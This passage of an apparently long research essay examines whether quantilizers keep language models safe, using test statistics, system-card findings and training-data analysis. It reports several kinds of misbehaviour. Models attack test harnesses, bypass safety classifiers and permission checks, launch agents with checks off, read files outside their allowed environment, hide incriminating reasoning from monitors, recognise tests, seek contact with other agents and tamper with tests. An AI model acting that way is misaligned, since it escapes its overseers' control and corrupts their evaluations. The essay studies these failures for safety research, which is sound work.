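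Angell and colleagues also found a more efficient way to estimate these rates. They adjust the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sample from that, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. If half of the less safe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original, then the original's rate of harm is about one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

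This would make the numbers in the first table easier to reach, but we would still need to know which harms to look for, and the judge would have to recognise them. If the unsafe version writes dangerous chemistry but never tampers with a test, a few hundred samples from it won't show how often the original tampers.

Another approach is to extrapolate from a small set of requests to a larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the chance that each request produces a certain harmful behaviour. It fits a trend to the ten riskiest requests and extends it to estimate the risk from the worst request in a much larger set. When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader test of worst-request forecasts, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low.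 If a forecast is ten times too low, the quantilizer's limit will be too low by the same factor.

### When tests differ from use

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. But Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also found that estimates for many requests could predict the average and worst risk on new ones, which helps if the new requests resemble the old ones.

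Agents make this problem harder because their situations vary more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent works on very difficult hacking exercises and can cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority elsewhere, because the test covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

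OpenAI also simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Even if none of the 54,000 tasks had been flagged, the upper bound on the rate of serious misbehaviour would be about one in 18,000, which rises to one in 180 for a 0.01-quantilizer. OpenAI warns that outside use differs from internal use. The flags also came from reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

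Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes several recent incidents that Anthropic's internal tests missed and outside evaluators caught. In one, the model read files outside its permitted environment. Anthropic says its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several agents. After the incidents became public, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

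### When models recognise tests

A test measures a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model doesn't act differently because it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use, and picked the questions that worked best for each model. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, with Claude Opus 4.6 first overall.

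These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they think about being tested unprompted. Published rates of unprompted awareness depend heavily on the method. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the network's internal activity showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of the main behavioural tests. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The September card for Mythos 5.1 again reports awareness that the model did not put into words.

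The limit given by the 3/n calculation can be much too low if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 200,000 of a million clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves in real use. The limit on its disaster rate rises from 3 to 15 in a million, and the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer rises from 3 to 15 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials can limit its disaster rate in real use.

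A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't prove that it behaves better under observation. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences. But they also cite experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to this awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. The average rate of awareness may also understate the problem for tests of disasters, which tend to need extreme scenarios. Mythos Preview clearly voiced this awareness mostly in scenarios that were extreme or hinted at testing, such as one in which the model was told that a hostile AI had stolen it.

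### When copies fail together

The 3/n limit requires independent trials. If a developer runs each of 1,000 situations 1,000 times, and whether a disaster occurs depends entirely on the situation, the million trials count as only 1,000 independent ones. The limit is then 3 in 1,000, which rises to 30% for a 0.01-quantilizer.

Deployed copies of one model also share weaknesses. Suppose a million copies each make one decision a day, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a day. If every copy fails in response to the same piece of news, which appears one day in a million, the average is still one a day, but a million failures happen at once. A financial system might survive one reckless trader every day but not a million on the same day. People panic together too, but the human record already includes those panics.

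Quantilizing can create this coordination even if γ has none. If 100 trading assistants each independently sell everything 1% of the time, the chance that they all do so together is 10^−200. But if selling everything ranks in the top 1% for each of them, 100 separate 0.01-quantilizers will all sell. Each assistant is then 100 times as likely to sell everything, which is the most its own quantilizer allows. These ratios multiply across copies, as they do over repeated decisions, so limiting joint harm requires a single quantilized choice for the whole group.

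Agents that communicate are even less independent. OpenAI sampled runs of the hacking test and found speculation about other agents and possible contact with them in 43% of Sol's sampled runs and under 4% of Astra's. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. These figures exclude communication between agents working for the same user in the same coding system, which OpenAI had also seen internally.

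### Are post-trained models safer than human text?

None of this makes a base model a safer choice. Human text includes threats, fraud and stories about murderous machines, and post-training is meant to remove much of this from the model's behaviour. Nobody has a record of a billion harmless decisions by a base model either. A developer might reasonably prefer a reference that has been trained to behave well and then tested, even though it will usually be less like a person. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better in almost every direct comparison.

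Direct comparisons of harmful behaviour are scarcer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose, in invented scenarios, between a safe action and one that would help an AI with bad goals, for example by avoiding shutdown. The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. After fine-tuning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it did so 34% of the time when a prompt told it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

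That is only a 1.3-fold improvement, and the prompt accounts for some of it. Random guessing would give 50%, so the base model's choices may reflect confusion as much as a tendency toward harm. Changing the pretraining data had a much larger effect. When about 1% of the data described AI systems behaving well in similar scenarios, the base model chose the harmful action 9% of the time. Post-training did not lower that rate further, and Tice and colleagues report that it rose slightly in several settings. They suggest that the post-training data covered misuse and offensive content rather than deception or power-seeking.

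*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the probabilities that related Qwen models give to one harmful answer. The instruction-tuned model made the answer far less likely than the base model did, but narrow fine-tuning on bad examples raised its probability back to about the base model's level. The comparison covers only one question and answer, but it suggests that post-training can suppress a harmful tendency without removing it. If so, a model that has behaved safely may not continue to do so after further training.

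The clearest gains are between successive products. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tasks, harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra when neither had instructions about when to ask for confirmation. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%. But even with a harm rate of 3.4%, a 0.01-quantilizer over Astra could still cause harm in every one of these tasks.

Logs of real use avoid some of the weaknesses of tests because the situations are real and there are far more of them. Suppose a developer has logs of 10 billion decisions with no known disaster, and monitoring would have caught half of any that occurred. The upper limit on the disaster rate is then six in 10 billion. With that limit, a 0.01-quantilizer making a million decisions a day could cause up to about 22 disasters a year. With the limit from a million clean tests, it could cause up to about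 110,000.

But milder misbehaviour does appear in the logs. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with their permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, and a utility function based on task completion would rank that behaviour highly. A 0.01-quantilizer over this model could raise the rate to almost 1%.

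### When each generation becomes the next reference

A record of safe use applies to only one version of a model, and developers keep replacing their models. If each model is trained on selected outputs of the previous one and then becomes the new reference, behaviour that people would find bizarre can become typical in a few steps.

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Sam Marks, 2022) examines this kind of training. A model first learns to imitate people doing a task, such as playing a video game, along with the scores they achieved. It then makes its own attempts at a high score, and these are added to its training data. In the version Marks favoured, the model aims for a result in, say, the top 5% of those seen so far. This is a quantilizer whose target rises as results improve. A commenter proposed the same gradual path under Jermyn's post.

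Marks hoped that the gradual change would make bad behaviour easier to catch. A deceptive strategy that earned a high reward would be unusual for the model at first, so it might appear rarely and hesitantly, giving people time to penalize it. But he warned that after enough training, deception and exploiting the reward could become normal for the model as well as high-scoring. He also noted that good and bad behaviour may differ only slightly, in which case the change could be sudden. He proposed testing this in simple simulated worlds, including one where an agent that should water tomatoes can cheat by putting a bucket on its head.

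An example with three kinds of trading plan shows how the drift works. People choose cautious plans 90% of the time, bold ones 9.9% and reckless ones 0.1%. More reckless plans have higher measured profits. Each generation learns to copy the top tenth of the previous generation's plans. The last column shows the results when half of the training data always comes from people, a remedy Marks suggested.

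| Generation | Cautious | Bold | Reckless | Reckless, with half human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| First model | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Second model | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Third model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14% |

No plan becomes more than ten times as likely from one generation to the next, so each model is a valid 0.1-quantilizer over its predecessor. But reckless plans have become 1,000 times as common as they are among people. As with resets of the fixed model during RL, a safety report that compares each model only with its predecessor would never show the cumulative increase.

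Keeping half of the data human slows the drift without stopping it. Let h be the human share of the data, r₀ the share of reckless plans among people and r their share in the current model. Until reckless plans fill the selected slice, their share in the next model is

h·r₀ + (1 − h)·r/q.

With h = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the second term multiplies the reckless share by five each time. The growth levels off only if 1 − h is smaller than q, so here more than 90% of the data must come from people. At 95%, reckless plans settle at 1.9 times the human rate, and a 0.1-quantilizer over the resulting model chooses them at most 19 times as often as people do. This calculation assumes that each model copies its training data exactly and that people wrote all the data labelled as human.

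## Is a current base model still a model of human text?

Current base models learn from a mixture of human and machine-written text. Developers collect some of the machine-written text by accident, in web pages that people wrote with AI. They add the rest deliberately, mostly late in pretraining, and it includes instructions and worked reasoning that developers used to save for post-training. So a developer who chooses the base model as γ does not get a model of purely human text, which would itself be a poor record of what people do.

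### AI-written pages on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and a main source of training text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was 32.8% for pages only in English. The share across all languages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

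Visokay and colleagues ran the detector open Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text. They measured false alarms on crawls from before 2022, when AI wrote almost nothing on the web. Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those crawls. On labelled test texts, it caught about 72% of fully AI-written English but only 36% of AI text in other languages. They used a statistical model to correct for false alarms and missed AI text. The fitted model suggests that Binoculars barely separates AI text from human text on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on open Pangram.

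*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same detector and got a much lower figure. The detector flagged 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, and over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT. The study did not correct for detector error, but that explains little of the gap. If the detector catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text (about the rate at which it flagged .com pages in 2021), a measured 10% implies a true share of about 13%. The two studies probably also differed in which pages they kept and how readily they flagged a page. The share of English pages with AI text is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three.

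Both figures include old pages, which lowers them. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes a study in which Graphite, a marketing firm, ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and listicles. The study found that AI has produced most of the text in about half of new articles since early 2025, and that this share has grown little since then. Graphite checked for false positives on articles from before ChatGPT, and GPTZero, which makes one of the detectors, reports error rates below 2%.

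*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on detectors. It describes collections of South Slavic web text whose compilers inspected the most common sites by hand. They removed 1% of the texts crawled in 2021 and 2022, and about 15 times that share from a 2024 crawl. The compilers consider text generators the likely cause.

### How much of this reaches a training corpus

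The training data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the main pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% of them come from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024.

The growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 16% of English pages contained AI text at that date. But Common Crawl publishes roughly one snapshot a month, so at most a quarter of the 104 snapshots came after ChatGPT. If those later snapshots averaged 9%, AI text would appear on about 2% of pages across all the snapshots. The developers removed duplicates, and an old page is likely to recur in more snapshots than a new one, so the share in the collected pages probably lies between 2% and 16%. Pew's lower figures would give a lower range.

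Filtering could raise or lower the share of AI text. Olmo 3's developers trained their quality filter to favour pages that resemble, among other things, two collections of chatbot conversations. They included the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and dropped many of the lowest-scoring ones, so a page that sounds like a chatbot may count several times. But they also removed spam, and Visokay and colleagues found AI text less often on well-connected sites: on 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites, compared with 27.5% of pages on the least central.

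Even when people wrote all of a base model's training text, another model may have helped select it. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes an educational version of a large web dataset, filtered with a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of pages. The developers removed 92% of the original dataset, which made each remaining page about 12.5 times as common. A quantilizer over web pages would do the same with q = 0.08 and the classifier's score as its utility function.

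### Text that developers add on purpose

Developers also deliberately produce machine-written text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports over 1.8 trillion tokens made by having a chat model rewrite web pages, either to clean up poor ones or to get new variants of good ones. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA produced another 2.1 trillion tokens by rewriting medium-high-quality pages with a Qwen3 model. A rewritten page may keep the original facts, but its wording comes from a post-trained model and reflects any habits that model has.

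Much of the added text enters during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining also called annealing. *ReMiT* (2026) defines it as the stage when the data shift from general web text towards a smaller, higher-quality mixture and the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, falls to nearly zero. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the stage as widespread in leading systems. Developers usually release the "base" model only after this stage.

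Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains 100 billion tokens:

| Type of text | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Code from GitHub | 10.0% |
| Synthetic Python code | 10.0% |
| Synthetic reasoning traces | 8.3% |
| Synthetic instruction data | 6.1% |
| Academic documents | 5.0% |

The synthetic types add up to about 57.5%. They differ in how much people contributed. For one set of questions, the developers had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice quizzes, so the knowledge came from people. The reasoning traces include some written by models such as QwQ and Gemini. To the extent that reasoning RL shaped those traces, the base model learns to imitate the results of RL before anyone applies RL to it.

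Other recipes use more synthetic text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models first trained on 2.28 trillion tokens of filtered web text. The pool for the second stage holds another 1.26 trillion tokens, 27.8% of which come from an NVIDIA dataset in the style of supervised fine-tuning. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes this dataset as synthetic text generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Synthetic web pages make up another 17.6% of the pool. A further 21.9% comes from a specialised dataset that seems to be the synthetic reasoning data mentioned in *Loop the Loopies!* If so, at least 67% of the second-stage pool is synthetic.

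The boundary between base model and post-training therefore now depends partly on when developers train on instruction data. Olmo 3's mid-training includes examples from Tülu 3, an instruction dataset built for supervised fine-tuning, with blank lines between the messages in place of chat formatting. Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes moving a substantial part of its instruction data into an earlier 300-billion-token annealing stage to reduce the fine-tuning needed later. Comparing that base model with the finished chat model would miss any changes the moved data had already made.

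### Effects on the base model

These late additions can have large effects even when they are a tiny share of all tokens. The synthetic part of Olmo 3's mid-training mix is about 1% of its pretraining and mid-training tokens combined. In one trial, Olmo 3's developers trained a model on 5 billion tokens of mostly synthetic mathematics and 5 billion tokens of other text. The mathematics was less than a thousandth the size of the main pretraining mix, but the model's score on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, rose by 38.2 points.

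That trial compared the model with itself before the extra training, so the falling learning rate may have contributed. A fairer trial compared training with the Reddit quizzes to an equally long run on web text alone. The quizzes added about 3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Developers also want base models to behave more like assistants. *Nemotron-H* adds 230 billion tokens of synthetic instruction-style text and reports that this helps base models follow instructions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) includes instruction-like data in annealing so that its models learn the format of the test questions. These reports focus on test scores and how well models follow instructions, and provide little evidence about whether the models still behave like people. The experiment by Tice and colleagues is more relevant to that question, because a small change to the pretraining data made a base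 model choose harmful actions far less often.

The reasoning traces make it harder to use a base model's repeated attempts at a problem as evidence of what RL adds. If the base model has trained on billions of tokens of these traces, the answers it can produce may come from another model's RL. Olmo 3's developers included such traces partly to prepare for RL-Zero, a version trained with RL directly from the base model. If that version learns to check its own work, the habit may already have been in the base model's training data.

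Many of the comparisons between base and RL models used Qwen models. *Olmo 3* classes Qwen2.5 as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model but not its full training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of its reasoning was learned from text written by people. Even if RL mostly sharpens what a base model can already do, that doesn't show that people could, or would, do the same.

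### How a mixed base model hides distance from people

Suppose a share s of the relevant training text comes from other models. They take some harmful action at rate A, and people take it at rate H. A base model that imitates this mixture perfectly takes the action at rate (1 − s)·H + s·A. Relative to people, it overrates the action by a factor of

λ = 1 − s + s·A/H.

This differs from the imitation error that Cohen and colleagues study, because here the model copies its data exactly and the problem lies in the data.

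For example, suppose human programmers tamper with a test once in a million tasks, and the models that wrote 10% of the training text tampered once in a thousand. The base model then tampers about once in 10,000 tasks, so λ is about 100. If RL raises the rate to 1%, that is about 100 times the base model's rate, just within the ceiling of a 0.01-quantilizer, but 10,000 times the human rate. Even if models wrote only 1% of the text, the base model would tamper 11 times as often as human programmers.

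Like imitation error, model-written text barely raises KL(people‖model). If it makes up 10% of the text, the KL is at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats.

Machine-written text can also make the reference safer. If the models that wrote it tamper less often than people, A is smaller than H and λ falls below one. Textbook-style prose and polite answers presumably contain fewer threats and frauds than the open web, so a developer could reasonably want a base model trained on them. But confidence in γ then has to come from evidence about models, as it does with a post-trained reference, and in this case they are the models that wrote the text.

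The drift can also pass from one generation of models to the next through pretraining data. NVIDIA uses Qwen3 to rewrite web pages for its datasets, which other developers use to train base models.

### Human text and human action

A model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would avoid most of this, but it would still be a model of what people write. The quantilizer argument relies on people rarely causing disasters, and writing is a skewed record of what people do. They write most about what is surprising, disputed or invented, and seldom about routine work.

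An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose traders make a million decisions, one of which crashes the market. One in every thousand ordinary decisions leads to a web page, while the crash leads to 1,000 pages. Half of all the pages about these decisions then describe the crash. A model that matched the pages perfectly would give a crash 500,000 times its true probability per decision.

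A prompt can reduce the error by asking for a document that records ordinary decisions, such as a trading log. But training corpora contain few such records. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind logins and text inside apps. Olmo 3's developers also removed documents with sensitive personal information from their academic collection, and they give a bank statement as an example of something a model should not learn from. The rule is reasonable, but a bank statement records what somebody did more faithfully than most web pages do. The developers also weighted their web text heavily towards science and software.

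Code, which makes up about 7% of Olmo 3's main mix, is a partial exception because a program in a public repository is itself something a programmer made. But a finished program seldom shows which commands the programmer ran, which files they chose not to delete, or when they stopped to ask a colleague. An agent that works on a computer for hours has to make those choices.

Writing can also understate harm. People hide fraud, so a model trained on text may give some kinds of fraud too little probability, which makes a quantilizer safer. But people also leave out routine precautions. If traders always call a colleague before placing a large order but never write about the call, a model of their writing may place the order without calling anyone.

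A further difficulty is that people don't carry out every plan they write. Suppose one in a thousand written trading plans is reckless, and traders carry out half of the cautious plans but only one in 2,000 of the reckless ones, because they reconsider or somebody stops them. About one in a million of the plans carried out is then reckless. An agent that perfectly imitates the written plans and executes each one acts recklessly once in a thousand decisions, 1,000 times as often as the traders, even without optimisation. A 0.01-quantilizer over the same plans could act recklessly in up to a tenth of its decisions.

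## Which distribution could honestly serve as the reference?

No available distribution meets every condition that the quantilizer guarantee places on γ. The most promising candidate is a model of recorded human work at one specific task, because we can use the same records to measure how often people cause disasters in that task. A system kept close to this reference loses little capability if the reference already succeeds once in a few dozen attempts and a program can check the results. For long tasks where the reference succeeds extremely rarely, the loss is prohibitive.

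### Five tests

Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal, describes what researchers typically assume about a reference: most courses of action drawn from it are harmless, and their measured reward is a good guide to how desirable they are. It suggests base models for this role in language tasks. But "most" is too weak for a quantilizer. If 99% of the plans in γ are harmless, a 0.01-quantilizer can still choose a harmful one every time. A reference should pass five stricter tests:

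- Its data have a known origin. Text written by other models brings in those models' rates of harm.
- It is specific to the task. A model of the whole web mixes traders with novelists who write about traders.
- A program can compute the probability of any output under it. Best-of-n sampling needs only draws, but KL penalties and audits need the probabilities.
- Someone has estimated its expected cost from evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as what happened after people made similar decisions.
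- It doesn't overrate harmful acts, especially those that people would never take.

People at work could pass every test except the third, since nobody can compute the probability that a trader will write a particular email. If a model replaces the people, that probability can be computed, but the model might fail the fifth test.

| Candidate | Known origin | Specific to the task | Computable | Cost estimated independently | No overrating |
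|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of text from before chatbots | Mostly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Model of text from before 1931 | Mostly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Model fine-tuned on recorded human work | Partly | Yes | Yes | Possible | Not assured |
| Current base model prompted as a careful professional | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Base model recovered from post-trained weights | No | No | Yes | No | No |
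| Imitator that asks when unsure | Depends on its data | Yes | In principle | Possible | Only under strong assumptions |

### Models of older text

A developer could exclude nearly all chatbot text by training only on documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Finance researchers have already built models with strict cutoff dates, because they can't fairly test whether a model predicts a crash it has already read about. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024, ten of them in 2022 or earlier. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists another family, ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes chat models by ChronoGPT's developers that learned only from data available before each cutoff.

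These models are small. The largest of the finance models has 4 billion parameters, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). But enough older text exists to train a bigger one. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) assembled about 600 billion tokens of papers, Reddit posts, fiction and news, limited where possible to text written by December 2022. At least three quarters of the web snapshots used for Olmo 3 also predate ChatGPT.

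Other groups have used much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a knowledge cutoff.

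Later text is difficult to keep out, and Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. This is a serious flaw for historical research but hardly matters for a quantilizer, because people wrote those passages too. Machine transcription is a greater concern. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages tend to insert modern facts that aren't on the page, which puts machine-written text into a supposedly human corpus. Older transcription software doesn't do this, but it makes so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%.

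The chat versions are less suitable than the base versions because their training used Claude models. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies during training, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter version replied in lists after this stage. Luo and colleagues restricted the replies in their instruction data to words from the historical source passage and a short list of function words, but Claude Opus wrote the instructions for their first thousand examples.

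Models trained only on old text are also less capable. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM scores 43%, talkie 56% and the much smaller modern base model Qwen3-4B 77%. When talkie is given example programs and 100 attempts at each Python problem, its correct solutions are all single lines or small changes to the examples. Its training text also predates electronic markets, so if a trading assistant used talkie as its reference, almost any sensible modern order would have a tiny probability under γ. A tight ceiling would then rule out good plans along with bad ones.

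A model of text from 2021 avoids most of that problem, but it still models what people write, and people write far more about crashes than about ordinary trading days. Nobody has measured how often its plans would cause a crash.

### Recorded human work

Records of people doing the task itself come closer to what the proof requires. Suppose a bank has records of three million orders placed by its traders, and their outcomes. If none caused a crash, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million of its traders' orders cause one. This estimate comes from human outcomes and doesn't depend on any model. The records may also include routine precautions that people seldom write about, such as calling a colleague before a large order.

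The estimate would not automatically apply to a model fine-tuned on these records. In situations the records don't cover, the model's behaviour probably still depends on the base model's pretraining. Even in situations they do cover, the model can give too much probability to acts the traders avoid.

Training a language model on many human choices doesn't ensure that it will match people in a given task. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a game in which players gather evidence before guessing. The score measured how often the best guess from that evidence would be right, and an ideal player would reach 68%. The 46 human players fell short of this by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the two versions of Centaur by 7.4 and 8.7 points, about as much as ordinary instruction-tuned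 models. These averages don't show how often Centaur makes any particular harmful choice.

For decisions that recur in nearly the same form, a developer could avoid imitation error by replacing the model with human records of similar cases. The system would draw 64 plans at random from those records and pick the best. Every plan would then come from the records, and the chance of picking any given plan would be at most 64 times its chance in a single random draw. This works for routine orders, but it fails when the situation is new or when a small difference from past cases makes an old plan dangerous.

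### Prompted and recovered base models

Prompting a current base model to write as a careful professional is much easier than collecting records. The prompt makes the model more specific to the task, but it can't remove machine-written text from the training data, and the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that the quality and length of the worked examples in a prompt can substantially change a base model's scores on reasoning tests. Longer examples generally helped on mathematics.

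Each prompt therefore defines a different γ, with its own expected cost. If a developer tries 100 prompts and keeps the one with the best results, a text can become up to 100 times as likely as it would be under a prompt picked at random from the 100. The AliceAI developers chose examples that gave consistently strong results across several models. That is sensible for measuring ability, but a developer who wants a safety guarantee has to settle on the prompt before estimating the cost, or count the selection as part of the optimisation.

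Some companies release only a post-trained model, so outsiders have tried to recover a base model from it. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b into a model that continues ordinary text. He assumed that the model retained most of what it had learned in pretraining, so a small change might make it behave like a base model again. He trained about 60 million added parameters, 0.3% of the model's total, on around 20,000 web documents.

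The recovered model no longer reasons step by step by default, and it answers requests that the post-trained model refuses. Morris says he recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", and he does not claim to have recovered its weights. Only OpenAI could measure that error, because only OpenAI has the original base model. The recovered model still shows some traces of post-training, as it sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation.

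Rarer traces would be harder to find. Training on 20,000 documents provides almost no direct evidence about behaviour that should appear in fewer than about one document in 7,000. If post-training had made some harmful act a thousand times as common, but still rare, this method could easily leave the increase in place. Critics quoted by VentureBeat also thought that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily on synthetic data. If they are right, even a perfect recovery would not produce a model of human text.

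### An imitator that asks when unsure

The pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues is the only candidate designed to avoid overrating. It hands the decision to a person when its plausible hypotheses conflict, but nobody seems to have built one for a language model.

A developer could build a rough version by fine-tuning several models on separate parts of the human record and asking a trader whenever the models disagree strongly about an order. This would catch errors caused by sparse data but miss any that all the models share from pretraining, which is a reason to start them from a model trained on text from before chatbots.

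### What a strict ceiling costs when answers can be checked

In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it requires no training. Suppose a base model's pass@64, its chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, equals an RL-trained model's pass@1. If a program can recognise correct answers, then drawing 64 replies from the base model and returning a correct one matches the RL model's accuracy, and no reply becomes more than 64 times as likely as under the base model.

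The actual ratio is often lower. If the base model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, a correct reply becomes pass@64/s times as likely. That is about 2 when s is one half and about 47 when s is 1%. In the earlier coding example, the base model passes the tests without tampering 1% of the time and by tampering once in a million attempts. Best-of-64 would pass 47% of the time and tamper about 47 times in a million, while RL without a KL penalty could train the model to tamper every time.

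Zhang and colleagues found that the RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.3% of their 120 AIME problems with one attempt, while the base model solved 30.0% with 16. So with a perfect checker, the base model would need fewer than 16 attempts to match the RL model's score. On MATH-500, an easier set, the base model's 16 attempts fell just short of the RL model's one, at 82.9% against 84.4%.

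These comparisons favor the base model. Sixteen of its AIME answers take about eight times as many tokens as one answer from the RL model. Zhang and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and dropped the least likely tokens, which makes common wordings much more likely than they are under the raw model. The ceiling of 16 is therefore relative to the base model at those settings.

The checker matters more, because a program can grade an AIME answer only if someone has already solved the problem. On new problems, the RL model still gets 19.3% without a checker, while the system with 16 drafts needs some way to pick the right one. Where a checker exists, as with formal proofs or well-tested code, the RL model can use it too. With 16 attempts, it solved 40.0% of the AIME problems, 10 percentage points more than the base model.

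Current base models may need fewer draws partly because the reasoning traces in their pretraining data already contain the results of other models' RL. A reference with less of this data would do better on the first test but would need more draws, and talkie would need far more.

### When success is one in a billion

The next table shows how the requirements grow as success becomes rarer, for a developer who wants a 95% chance of success and at most a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per task.

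| Success rate per draw | Draws needed | Density ratio of a correct reply | Highest acceptable disaster rate under γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 9.5 | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 95 | 1 in 950,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 950,000 | 1 in 9.5 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 950 million | 1 in 9.5 trillion |

At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the attempts in the last row would use 30 trillion tokens for a single task, about five times Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. The developer would also need to observe about 28 trillion decisions without a disaster to show that γ was safe enough.

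Success rates this low are easy to reach on long tasks. If a task has 200 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. A program that could check every step would remove the need for nearly all of this computation. With up to three draws per step, the system would get each step right 99.9% of the time and finish the task 82% of the time, using at most 600 short draws. But the guarantee would be no stronger, because a successful run would still be about 1.2 billion times as likely as under the base model.

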